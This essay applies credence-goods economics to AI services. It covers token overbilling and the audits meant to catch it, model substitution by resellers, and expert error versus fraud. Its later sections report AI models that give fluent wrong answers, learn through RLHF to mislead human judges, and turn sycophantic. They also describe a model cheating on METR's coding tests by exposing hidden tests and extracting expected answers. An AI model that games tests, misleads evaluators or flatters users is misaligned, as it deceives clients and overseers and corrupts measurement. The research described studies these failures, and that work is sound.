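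They propose an auction in which sellers bid a price and an expected quality, and the winner earns more the further it beats the runner-up, so it would choose brief reasoning. But the auction guarantees the client only what the second-best seller could offer her, which is 50 cents here, so the seller may keep the savings. In simulations of a related auction, *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) found margins between 10% and 71%, depending on the task and the quality required. Someone also has to measure the quality of the answers, which the buyer of a credence good can't do.

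Some sellers let clients adjust the amount of reasoning. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (2026) studies a seller that sets both the default amount and the price per token. A client who turns the setting down saves money, but she still has to judge whether the shorter reasoning was enough. An agent may also reason too long because it misjudged the task, and the client cannot tell from the bill whether this happened.

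### How the same answer can cost four tokens or seven

A seller can overcharge without changing the work. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) gives the example of a client who asks where a conference will take place. The model answers "Tangier, Morocco" in four tokens. A model's vocabulary contains both long and short pieces of text, so the same words can be split into tokens in many ways. Only the seller can see which split the model produced, so it can claim a longer one with seven tokens. The client then pays 75% more for the same answer, while the seller's costs don't change.

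Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* that competition can make overreporting tokens more tempting. A dishonest seller can halve its price per token and report twice as many tokens. It earns the same on each answer as an honest rival but looks cheaper, so it attracts more clients. Erlei and Meub's simulated clients made a similar mistake when they chose experts by price and ignored the incentives behind it.

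One remedy is to make sellers disclose how likely the model was to produce each token, which would expose very improbable splits. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest split that still looks plausible is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. But a seller could use a simple shortcut to find a split that is long enough to overcharge for a small Llama model's answers, by up to 11.2% when the model was free to use rare tokens and by 0.28% when it had to stick to likelier ones.

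### Why the price has to follow the characters

Another remedy is to set prices so that the seller gains nothing by misreporting how a text was split into tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues consider schemes in which the price of a text is the sum of the prices of its tokens. If two splits of the same text had different prices, the seller would gain by reporting the more expensive one, so every split has to cost the same. The vocabulary includes each character as a token, so one possible split is into single characters, and the price of a text must equal the sum of the prices of its characters. "Damascus" has to cost the same whether the seller reports two tokens or eight single-letter tokens. A fixed price per token can't meet this condition, because most tokens contain several characters.

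Charging per character makes a seller's margin vary between answers, because the seller's costs still depend on the number of tokens. Suppose a seller charges 10 per token, each token costs it 8, and tokens average four characters. Switching to 2.50 per character would keep its average margin roughly the same, but text with five characters per token would bring in 12.50 per token, while text with three would bring in only 7.50, less than the token's cost. In tests on the small Llama model, a seller that had made 20% on every answer under per-token pricing would still have made money on 92.4% of them after switching. Its losses came from answers with few characters per token, such as those in languages other than English. The proof allows different prices for different characters, so the seller could charge more for Thai letters, for example, but that wouldn't help with languages that share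 the English alphabet.

Pricing by character leaves other ways to cheat. Artola Velasco and colleagues note that a seller could make its model wordier. The proof applies to text the client can see, but when the reasoning is hidden, a seller can invent characters as easily as tokens.

### An audit that accumulates evidence

*Auditing Pay-Per-Token* keeps token prices and adds an outside auditor with access to the seller's model. The auditor asks a question, receives an answer with its reported tokens, and uses the model to estimate how many tokens it would need on average to write that answer. The reported number minus the estimate is the excess, *E*. The auditor also keeps a score, *M*, which starts at 1 and changes after each answer:

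new *M* = old *M* × (1 + *λE*)

Here *λ* is a small number that determines how much each answer counts. If the score passes 20, the auditor flags the seller.

For an honest seller, *E* averages zero, so the score does not tend to grow. If *λ* is small enough that the score never goes negative, the chance that an honest seller's score ever passes 20 is at most 5%, however long the audit lasts. A dishonest seller's excess compounds. The researchers set *λ* to 0.07 for the small Llama model. If the excess were exactly three tokens per answer, the score would grow by 21% per answer and pass 20 after 16 answers. With an excess of one token, it would take 45 answers.

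Real estimates are noisier, but in simulations the audit caught dishonest sellers after fewer than about 70 answers. It never flagged an honest seller in 150 audits of each of three models. The auditor can also use old bills that clients have saved, so a seller can't avoid detection by becoming honest when the audit begins.

### How a dishonest seller can pass an audit

In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this audit and two others against sellers who knew how the audits worked, and all three failed.

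The worst failure was in CoIn, an audit of hidden reasoning. The seller submits a sealed record of the reasoning, and the auditor checks whether samples from it are coherent and relevant to the answer. Hoque and colleagues padded the record with repeated material, which looked as relevant as the original. In the most permissive setting, they inflated the token count by an average of 1,469% without detection, which would raise a $100 bill to $1,569. Rejecting exact duplicates reduced the inflation but didn't stop it.

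Another audit, PALACE, predicts the length of the hidden reasoning from the question and the answer. It learns from examples the seller supplies. Hoque and colleagues tampered with those examples and raised its predictions by 247% on average in the cases they targeted.

The sequential test did better, partly because the auditor can read all the reasoning. But a seller could still inflate its total bill by 50.85% by heavily overstating a few answers and slightly understating the rest. Because the test multiplies its evidence, many small shortfalls can keep the score low while the total bill rises. The original guarantee of detection with a constant *λ* holds only if the excess doesn't vary too much between answers. Hoque and colleagues also found that the auditor's estimates tended to be too high, which let the seller overcharge more. The original paper proves that the estimates are right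 on average, which could still be true if most are slightly high and a few are far too low.

Hoque and colleagues object that each of these audits relied on records that the seller supplied or could influence, though they don't claim that a reliable audit is impossible.

### Evidence the seller does not control

A meter inside secure hardware, a sealed part of a processor that the machine's operator can't tamper with, could provide independent evidence. It would count the tokens and sign a receipt, which would settle how the model had split a visible answer into tokens. But when the reasoning is hidden, the seller could feed padded text to the meter and get a valid receipt for it. The receipt therefore has to cover the computation that produced the text as well as the count.

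An outside party could also rerun the model, or the seller could supply a cryptographic proof that it had run the model as claimed. Both require a lot of computing resources. *TensorCommitments* (2026), which proposes a less demanding method, reports that a proof takes 803 seconds and a rerun needs a graphics processor with 71 GB of memory. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) discusses a lighter technique that stops a seller from altering its token records later, but notes that it doesn't prove the records were true to begin with.

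*IMMACULATE* (2026) saves money by checking only a sample of requests, since a seller has to cheat on a sizable fraction of them to gain much. If it cheats on 5%, a random sample of 100 will catch at least one false bill more than 99% of the time. This works only if the seller can't tell in advance which requests the auditor will check. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) proposes matching every request to one receipt tied to the computation, then recalculating the bill from the receipts.

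Of the defences that *From Models to Services* (2026) surveys, clients can use only output comparison without the seller's help, and it can't verify a bill. Even a perfect meter would give the client only verifiability. Hoque and colleagues leave out tokens that a model really produced but didn't need, because they treat those as a question of efficiency rather than honest billing. A seller that could no longer bill for tokens its model never produced could still profit by making its agent reason longer, just as a garage whose customers check the parts can still fit an unnecessary cooler.

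### A cheaper model under the same name

A seller who charges for one AI model and runs a cheaper one is like a mechanic who bills for a cooler and fits a gasket. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, call this model substitution. The substitute may be a smaller model or a compressed copy of the advertised one that stores its numbers less precisely. A seller may also switch models for a more innocent reason, such as heavy demand.

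Compressed copies are hard to detect from their answers. Cai and colleagues trained programs to distinguish text written by four models from text written by their compressed copies, and the programs were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model what it is doesn't help much either. A compressed copy gives the same name as the original, and a seller can instruct a model to give a false name. A seller could also recognize common test questions and send only those to the model it advertises.

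Comparing many answers statistically works better. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. The answers from 11 of them differed from those of the versions Meta released. This doesn't show that the 11 cheated, since sellers may also modify a model to add features.

Honest sellers also use different settings, such as how much randomness they allow in the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a method meant to distinguish these differences from substitution. It scores how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model. A change of settings tends to shift all the scores together, while occasional substitution leaves a few that stand out. With 200 requests, the method wrongly flagged each of 26 apparently honest services at most 6.9% of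 the time. When a cheaper model answered 10% of requests, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 tests. In one of the other three, the substitute was an older release of the same model, and the method never detected it. The method also requires a copy of the advertised model, so outsiders can't use it on models that developers keep private.

The most worrying results come from unofficial resellers of AI models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 such services in use across 187 research papers and tested three of them. Of the 24 model offerings checked with questions designed to identify the model behind the answers, 11 failed. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through the resellers. A client with a single medical question would have had no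 way to notice the difference. Zhang and colleagues caution that a mismatch doesn't prove intent, and they don't apply these results to the 14 services they didn't test.

### Subscriptions as a form of capitation

Billing by the token works like fee-for-service, and a flat subscription with unlimited use works like capitation. The subscriber pays the same however much the agent does, so the seller gains nothing by inventing tokens or prolonging the reasoning. But the seller still pays to generate every token, so it earns more if the agent reasons briefly or stops searching early, or if a cheaper model does the work. It also earns more from people who rarely use the service, just as a doctor paid by capitation earns more from healthy patients.

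Sellers have the technical means to do less work on a request. Artola Velasco and colleagues mention in *Test-Time Compute Games* that GPT-5 adjusts its depth of reasoning to each request. This is useful if it saves effort on easy questions, and it isn't evidence that OpenAI skimps on hard ones. But the client often can't tell from the answer whether her question got the effort it needed.

Some subscriptions still let the seller profit from unnecessary work. In Sun and colleagues' list of agent services as of May 2025, Manus charged $19 a month for 1,900 credits, enough for two or three complex tasks. If the agent uses more credits when it does more work, and clients who run out have to buy more, unnecessary steps can increase the seller's income. AgentGPT, also on the list, charged $40 a month and limited customers to 30 agents a day, with 25 rounds of work each. This is closer to capitation,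 with a limit on how much any client can cost the seller.

A subscription that charges by the token once an allowance runs out resembles Ellis and McGuire's mixed system, except that the charge for each extra token may exceed the seller's cost. If it does, the seller loses money on each token within the allowance and makes money on each one beyond it, so it gains from doing too little work for clients who stay within their allowance and too much for those who exceed it.

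## Telling honest error from fraud

A careful dentist can misread an x-ray, whereas a seller is unlikely to inflate a token count by accident. In their survey, Balafoutas and Kerschbamer nevertheless describe every unnecessary filling recommended in the Zurich study as fraud. Whether the cause is error or fraud matters when choosing a remedy, because punishing an honest expert for his mistakes can make his treatment worse.

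### An honest expert who is right 80% of the time

Take the standard market again. Half the clients have the major problem, a solution is worth 10, and the two treatments cost the expert 2 and 6. Now suppose that his diagnosis is right only 80% of the time, whichever problem the client has. If he always follows it, 100 clients fare as follows:

| | Diagnosed minor, cheap treatment | Diagnosed major, costly treatment |
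|---|---|---|
| **50 with the minor problem** | 40 treated correctly | 10 overtreated |
| **50 with the major problem** | 10 undertreated | 40 treated correctly |

He solves 90 of the 100 problems, which is worth an average of 9 per client, and his treatments cost an average of 4, so the surplus is 5, compared with 6 for an expert who is always right. Following the diagnosis is still the best he can do, because giving everyone the costly treatment yields 4 and giving everyone the cheap one yields 3. Although he never cheats, he undertreats 10% of his clients and overtreats another 10%.

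If researchers sent a patient with a minor problem to 180 honest experts with a 20% error rate, about 36 would recommend the costly treatment. In Zurich, 50 of 180 dentists recommended an unnecessary filling. The researchers deliberately chose an easy case, so 20% is probably too high an error rate for it, but the comparison shows how much apparent fraud honest mistakes could produce.

The surplus falls by 0.5 for every 10 percentage points of accuracy lost. At 60% accuracy it is 4, the same as when everyone gets the costly treatment. An expert who is less accurate than that serves his clients best by ignoring his diagnosis and giving them all the costly treatment. He would then overtreat every client with a minor problem, and an undercover customer could not distinguish him from a cheat.

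### How a penalty makes an honest expert overtreat

*Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* mentions that economists can treat liability as an infinite punishment for failing to solve the problem. Such a punishment does great harm to an expert who is wrong 20% of the time, but none to one who is never wrong.

Suppose the expert charges the same price for either treatment, as he does under liability without verifiability, and pays the client a penalty if her problem stays unsolved. After a "minor" diagnosis, the cheap treatment saves him 4 but has a 20% chance of failing, so he chooses it only if 0.2 times the penalty is below 4. A penalty above 20 therefore makes him give everyone the costly treatment. After a "major" diagnosis, the cheap treatment has an 80% chance of failing, so any penalty above 5 deters him from using it. He follows his diagnosis only if the penalty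 is between 5 and 20.

The same calculation for other levels of accuracy gives these limits:

| Diagnosis is right | Surplus if he follows it | He undertreats everyone below a penalty of | He overtreats everyone with a minor problem above a penalty of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 4 | No limit |
| 90% | 5.5 | 4.4 | 40 |
| 80% | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 70% | 4.5 | 5.7 | 13.3 |
| 60% | 4 | 6.7 | 10 |

A penalty of 10, which equals the client's loss, works at every accuracy above 60%. Heavier penalties become riskier as diagnosis becomes less accurate, so a court or regulator that wants to be strict should first ask how often a competent expert gets this kind of case wrong.

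Equal markups are even more fragile. When the expert earns the same on both treatments, he loses nothing by choosing the costly one, so any penalty gives him a reason to prefer it. Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues (2023), in *Serving Consumers in an Uncertain World*, reach this result for experts who are selfish or only moderately altruistic. They propose letting the expert earn more on the cheap treatment to compensate him for the risk of paying the penalty. The prices of 6 and 8 that students most often posted in the 2011 experiment do this. If diagnoses are 80% accurate and the penalty is between 2.50 and 10, these prices would lead a self-interested expert to follow his diagnosis.

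Doctors practise defensive medicine when they order tests or treatments mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The example shows why even a small chance of error can produce a lot of it. A doctor facing a penalty above 20 gives the costly treatment to patients who, by his own diagnosis, have an 80% chance of not needing it. He has read the evidence correctly and may be sincere when he tells them he wants to be safe, but they pay for a precaution that mostly protects him.

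### When the expert has to look first

Accuracy also depends on how hard the expert tries. A client usually can't tell a thorough inspection from a glance, so the expert can skip the work and guess.

Equal markups give him no reason to do otherwise. If he earns 1 on either treatment and an inspection costs him 0.50, he makes 1 by guessing and only 0.50 by looking. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2007), in *Experts vs. discounters*, work out which prices would pay for the inspection. The expert diagnoses for free, sells the costly treatment at cost, recovers the cost of inspecting through the cheap treatment, and compensates the client if the cheap treatment fails. In the standard market, if an inspection costs 0.50 and always finds the problem, this means prices of 3 and 6 and a penalty of 2:

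| What the expert does | Average markup | Cost of inspecting | Average penalty | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspects and treats accordingly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives everyone the costly treatment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives everyone the cheap treatment | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Guessing no longer pays, though the model again has to assume that an indifferent expert does the right thing.

These prices have another weakness. A client who has just learned for free that her problem is minor can buy the cheap treatment for 2 from a discounter, a seller who offers no diagnosis. If the trip costs her less than 1, she will go, and the expert can't recover the cost of his inspection. Dulleck and Kerschbamer find that experts may respond by inspecting only some clients and recommending the cheap treatment to the rest without looking. That makes a "minor" diagnosis less reliable, so clients have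 a reason to stay with the seller who compensates them if the diagnosis is wrong.

If the trip costs 0.60, for example, the expert inspects three clients out of four. Of the clients he tells that their problem is minor, 20% have the major one. The honest expert who is right 80% of the time has the same failure rate, so a client whose cheap treatment fails learns nothing about which of the two she hired. Across many clients, overtreatment would reveal the difference, because the honest expert overtreats a fifth of his clients with minor problems and the one who skips inspections overtreats none.

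Many garages and computer repair shops charge for the diagnosis and waive the fee if the client buys the repair, which stops clients from leaving with free advice. But this also tempts a dishonest shop to skip the inspection, collect the fee and send the client elsewhere, perhaps by claiming that the parts will take weeks to arrive.

If inspection always finds the problem, a failed cheap treatment proves that the expert didn't inspect. *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* assumes that inspection can miss the problem, so failure no longer proves that he didn't. It also assumes that only the client knows whether the treatment worked, as with a headache. To motivate the expert to inspect, the contract should pay him little when the cheap treatment fails. But if a client's bill is much smaller after a failure, she will claim that she is still ill even when she is cured.

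Bester and Dahm's contract reduces this conflict by giving a client who reports failure the costly treatment, which is worthless to her if she is already cured. This solves the problem completely if she loses nothing by waiting for the second treatment. If waiting does hurt her, the contract can fail when the cost of a diagnosis is neither very low nor very high. Hiring a separate diagnostician removes the conflict, because the contract can then pay the diagnostician little after a failure and pay the person who carries out the treatment a lot, so that her total bill gives the client no reason to lie.

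Pesendorfer and Wolinsky (2003), in *Second Opinions and Price Competition*, study experts who compete for clients when a contract can't depend on success. In their model, all treatments cost the same, so an expert who has made a diagnosis has no reason to lie about it. The only problem is that he may not put in the effort to make one. Clients can collect several opinions, so an expert who guesses risks being contradicted. But price competition reduces what he earns from winning a client, so he still puts in too little effort, and limiting that competition can help. An expert in this model can therefore give bad advice without intending to sell unnecessary work.

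### An experiment with uncertain diagnosis

Balafoutas and colleagues tested some of these ideas on 576 students in Innsbruck, half acting as experts and half as clients. They met in changing pairs for 24 rounds. Forty percent of clients had the major problem, a solution was worth 150, and the treatments cost the expert 20 and 60. Clients could see which treatment they got. An expert whose cheap treatment failed paid the client 50.

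The researchers fixed the price of the cheap treatment at 60 and varied the price of the costly one. The expert earned more on the cheap treatment when the costly one was priced at 80, the same on both at 100, and more on the costly one at 120. In half the rounds, insurance paid the client's bill in return for a fixed premium. Some experts received a diagnosis that was always right, some received one that was right 70% of the time, and the rest chose how much accuracy to buy.

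The paper's February 2026 revision, titled *Diagnostic uncertainty and insurance coverage in credence goods markets*, gives the following results for experts who could not choose their accuracy. The last row is calculated from the costs and values in the experiment.

| | Diagnosis always right | Diagnosis right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that followed the diagnosis | 76.8% | 70.4% |
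| Clients willing to trade | 94.7% | 90% |
| Average surplus gained by following it instead of giving everyone the costly treatment | 24 | 3.6 |

The gap of about six points understates the change in behaviour, because an expert who gives everyone the costly treatment still appears to follow his diagnosis whenever it is "major". If all the deviations came from such experts, the share who really used the diagnosis would have been about 61% when it was always right and 45% when it was sometimes wrong.

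It is much less clear that the others were cheating. With 70% accuracy, giving everyone the costly treatment wasted only 3.6 per client on average and protected both sides from a failure. Balafoutas and colleagues acknowledge that an expert might choose it out of caution or concern for the client. They also suggest that uncertainty may give an expert an excuse to sell the more profitable treatment, because he can tell himself that the diagnosis might have been wrong. The researchers didn't ask experts what they believed, so we can't tell from the data which motive they had.

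Experts did respond to money. They followed the diagnosis about 12 percentage points more often when the cheap treatment earned more than when markups were equal, and about 7 or 8 points less often when the costly treatment earned more. The 12-point increase is partly a response to the penalty. After a "minor" diagnosis with 70% accuracy, the cheap treatment has a 22% chance of failing, so the expert expects to lose about 11 by choosing it, which an extra markup of 20 more than offsets.

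Experts who had to pay for accurate diagnoses mostly bought too little accuracy. Perfect accuracy cost 10 and would have produced the largest surplus, but experts chose it only 14% of the time. The most common choice was 80% accuracy, which cost 3.6. Experts bought no information 18% of the time (16% when clients paid for themselves and 21% when they were insured). Experts who had shown more concern for others in a separate test, on at least one of two measures, bought more accuracy. Those measures didn't predict whether experts followed a diagnosis they had been given.

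Insurance therefore made both diagnosis and treatment somewhat worse. It still raised total surplus in the markets with fixed accuracy, because 98% of insured clients traded, compared with 87% of uninsured ones.

### Bad decisions that come from a lack of skill

In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) looked for differences in skill among radiologists who diagnose pneumonia from chest x-rays. Patients were assigned to radiologists more or less at random, so each radiologist saw a similar mix of cases. The radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more real cases. A lack of skill would explain this, because it produces more of both false alarms and missed cases. If the radiologists were equally skilled and some were just more willing to diagnose pneumonia, whether from greed or caution, those radiologists would have more false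 alarms but miss fewer real cases.

In their model, differences in skill account for 39% of the variation in radiologists' decisions. The model also suggests that less skilled radiologists diagnose pneumonia more readily because they know they might miss it and consider a missed case worse than a false alarm. They resemble the expert with 60% accuracy, who does best by giving everyone the costly treatment. A payer who looked only at how often each radiologist diagnosed pneumonia might conclude that the least skilled were the greediest.

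Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) found a similar mixture of mistakes in decisions about whom to test for a heart attack. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, they used a machine-learning model to predict each patient's risk, then compared the predictions with doctors' decisions and the patients' outcomes. Doctors tested many patients at predictably low risk, who did not benefit. They also failed to test many at predictably high risk, some of whom later had serious heart problems or died.

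Payment for tests could explain the unnecessary ones, but it can't easily explain why doctors didn't test some patients who needed it. Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that doctors use too simple a picture of risk and give too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. A doctor might know something about a patient that the model doesn't include. The later health of the untested patients is important evidence on this point, because they should have done better than the model predicted if doctors had good private reasons for not testing them. Paying less for tests would address only the overtesting, and could lead doctors to miss even more heart attacks.

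### Overtreatment out of kindness

A doctor can also knowingly overtreat without gaining from it. If diagnoses are 80% accurate, a patient with a "minor" diagnosis has a 20% chance of needing the costly treatment. Giving it to her straight away is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 to her and costs 4 more than the cheap treatment. A kind doctor should therefore recommend the cheap treatment if the patient pays the difference, but has a reason to recommend the costly one if an insurer pays.

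Economists call this benevolent provider moral hazard. *Overtreatment and benevolent provider moral hazard* (Lagarde and Blaauw, 2022) examines it among South African doctors. Doctors can also respond to insurance out of self-interest. In Lu's experiment in Chinese hospitals, insurance raised the cost of prescriptions only when doctors expected a share of the money. Contrary to the theory, the more altruistic experts in Innsbruck did not overtreat insured clients significantly more than other experts did. How much overtreatment comes from kindness probably depends on how doctors are paid and how expensive the better treatment is.

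### Evidence that can separate the explanations

A single wrong treatment rarely reveals its cause. Baumann and Rasch (2023), in *Second Opinions and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Expert Markets*, note that an inappropriate recommendation may come from an uncertain diagnosis, even though people often propose second opinions as a check on fraud. If two honest experts are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will contradict each other in 32% of cases. Patterns across many cases are more informative. The models and studies above suggest roughly the following:

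| Cause of the wrong treatments | If the expert earns more from them | Direction of the mistakes | If the client is well informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | More of them | Towards profit | Fewer |
| Fear of a penalty | More of them | Towards the costly treatment | Unclear, since she may also be readier to sue |
| Kindness at an insurer's expense | No change | Towards the costly treatment | Little change |
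| Too little effort | More, if guessing becomes more profitable | Towards whichever guess pays best | Fewer, if she can tell that he didn't look |
| Lack of skill | No change | Both ways | No change, unless she spots the mistake |

The most useful sign of fraud is that experts' decisions change with what they earn from them while their clients' problems stay the same. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite a study of Medicare data by Baker, which found that doctors ordered many more MRI scans once they had acquired a scanner and could bill for the scans themselves. Owning a scanner probably doesn't make a doctor worse at judging who needs a scan. It could make scans quicker to arrange, though, and some of the additional ones may have been useful. Money also affects effort. The experts in Innsbruck bought less accuracy for insured clients, so those clients' treatment could get worse without anyone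 lying about a diagnosis.

Mistakes that cost the expert money are the strongest sign of honest error, as with the mechanics who overlooked a missing tail-light they could have charged to replace. By contrast, an undercover study of Indian life insurance agents by Anagol and others found that as few as 5% of recommendations were suitable, and that agents commonly recommended products that paid them higher commissions. Random error would sometimes have favoured the customer instead. But mistakes that all point towards more treatment are weaker evidence of fraud, because experts who are frightened, kind or unskilled can make them too.

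Comparisons between informed and ordinary clients are hard to interpret. A 1993 study by Domenighetti and others found that people with a doctor in the family were much less likely to have surgery. An honest surgeon who overestimates the benefits of an operation should also overestimate them for a doctor's relatives, so the gap may point to fraud. But these families may also choose better surgeons, describe symptoms more precisely or catch an honest mistake before the operation. Johnson and Rehavi's study of doctors giving birth is more convincing because it also compared hospitals with different financial incentives.

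Researchers can run these tests much more cleanly on an AI agent than on a dentist, because they can give it the identical case hundreds of times and change only the payment, the instructions or what the client appears to know. When Erlei and Meub changed one sentence of the instructions, undertreatment fell. The model always had the right diagnosis, so the drop reflected a change in its willingness to cheat. If an agent makes the same mistakes whatever it is told about payment, and some of those mistakes go against its seller's interest, error is the more likely explanation, and changing its incentives is unlikely to help.

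## How AI agents produce wrong work that looks right

The mechanics who overlooked a missing tail-light made a mistake that anyone could see by walking round the car. A language model's mistakes are usually harder to spot because it writes wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Many of these mistakes happen because the model lacks the relevant knowledge. But training can also favour errors that people or automatic tests miss, and work containing them can look a lot like fraud.

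### Fluent guesses

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

Kalai and colleagues trace language models' plausible but false statements to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so if a person's birthday appears only once in the training text, the model has little to distinguish it from the other 364 dates. They prove that, under idealized conditions, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

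Models often invent references to published work, even though people mention the same publications many times, which should make them easier to get right. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting made-up cases that they believed were real. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that these errors have a different cause and occur because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

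Later training could teach a model to admit what it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models works against this. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, guessing earns 0.3 on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing therefore wins however poor the guess. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the same guess earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, and the model does better to decline. With a chance *p* of being right and a penalty *L* for being wrong, a guess earns on average

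*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 make guessing worthwhile above 50%, 75% and 90% confidence. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". A client who can't recognize a wrong answer grades in much the same way, because she sees only whether she got an answer.

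In 2026 they tested a simple remedy on 4,326 factual questions. The model answers each question twice, compares the answers, and declines to answer if they disagree. The shares below are calculated from their published scores.

| Model | One answer: right / wrong / declined | With the check: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% / 1% | 61% / 9% / 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% / 7% | 42% / 14% / 44% |
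| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% / 4% | 36% / 15% / 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% / 33% | 34% / 20% / 46% |

The check cut errors for every model, by two-thirds for three of the four. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who wants to top an accuracy ranking has a reason to leave it out. When the researchers put the scoring rule into the question, the version with the check scored higher at every penalty. Even with the rule in the question, models without the check remained overconfident, and at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

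This shows that accuracy rankings discourage a useful fix, but not that any developer has rejected one for that reason. Developers can also penalize wrong answers in training, whatever the rankings reward. They would have to choose the penalty carefully, because a penalty of 9 also discourages a model from answering when it is 85% sure. A heavy penalty similarly pushes an honest mechanic to fit the expensive part.

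### Training on approval

Many developers train models on human judgements, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If raters approve a convincing wrong answer, the training rewards the model as it would for a correct one.

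In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models learn to produce wrong work that looks right. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For the story questions, they tried one reward model built for the task and another built from general chatbot ratings. People then had three minutes to judge each story answer, with access to the story, and ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on tests they wrote themselves.

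| Task | Wrong work approved before training | Wrong work approved after | Change in approval of all work, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 |
| Stories, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 |

The share of correct work barely changed. On the story questions, the trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the tests the judges wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the judge's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The program written before training passed 58.3% of the full set.

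These results now look much weaker than they did in 2024. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check whether the answer was right. Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward, using a newer model and giving both it and the reward model enough of the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original experiment had shown no gain.

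They reran only one of the three versions and did not repeat the part with human judges. In the original setup, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose. When they put the cuts back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall, so the cuts don't fully explain the original result. Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as a realistic feature of human evaluation. That poorly describes how a competent developer would train a model to answer questions about stories, but it better fits a client buying a credence good, who has to decide whether to approve a legal memo without knowing the law.

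Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval can teach a model to mislead. They note that this has happened in commercial products, but the developers of those products used feedback from users, who are in the client's position, instead of from hired raters. More recent work has concentrated on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the person it is talking to. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how training can strengthen this tendency. If raters prefer answers that accept what they already believe, the reward model learns to reward agreement, and further training can make the model more agreeable until it endorses false premises.

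A client who questions an agent's work can make it worse. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking "Are you sure?" changed the answer in 4% to 11% of cases, although the question gives the model no new information. Some of those changes may have been corrections, but a client who can't evaluate the answers can't tell whether the new one is better. The researchers think their data are consistent with training on approval as the cause, but they could not look inside the models to confirm it.

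### Passing the test without doing the task

A developer or client can use automatic tests instead of relying on people's impressions, but an agent may find a way to pass the tests without doing the work. This was a large enough problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to spoil an attempt to measure what the model could do.

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden method. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another,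 it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

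METR doesn't consider any of these figures reliable. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Even the lowest figure depends on how much of the cheating METR caught, because any it missed still counts as a success.

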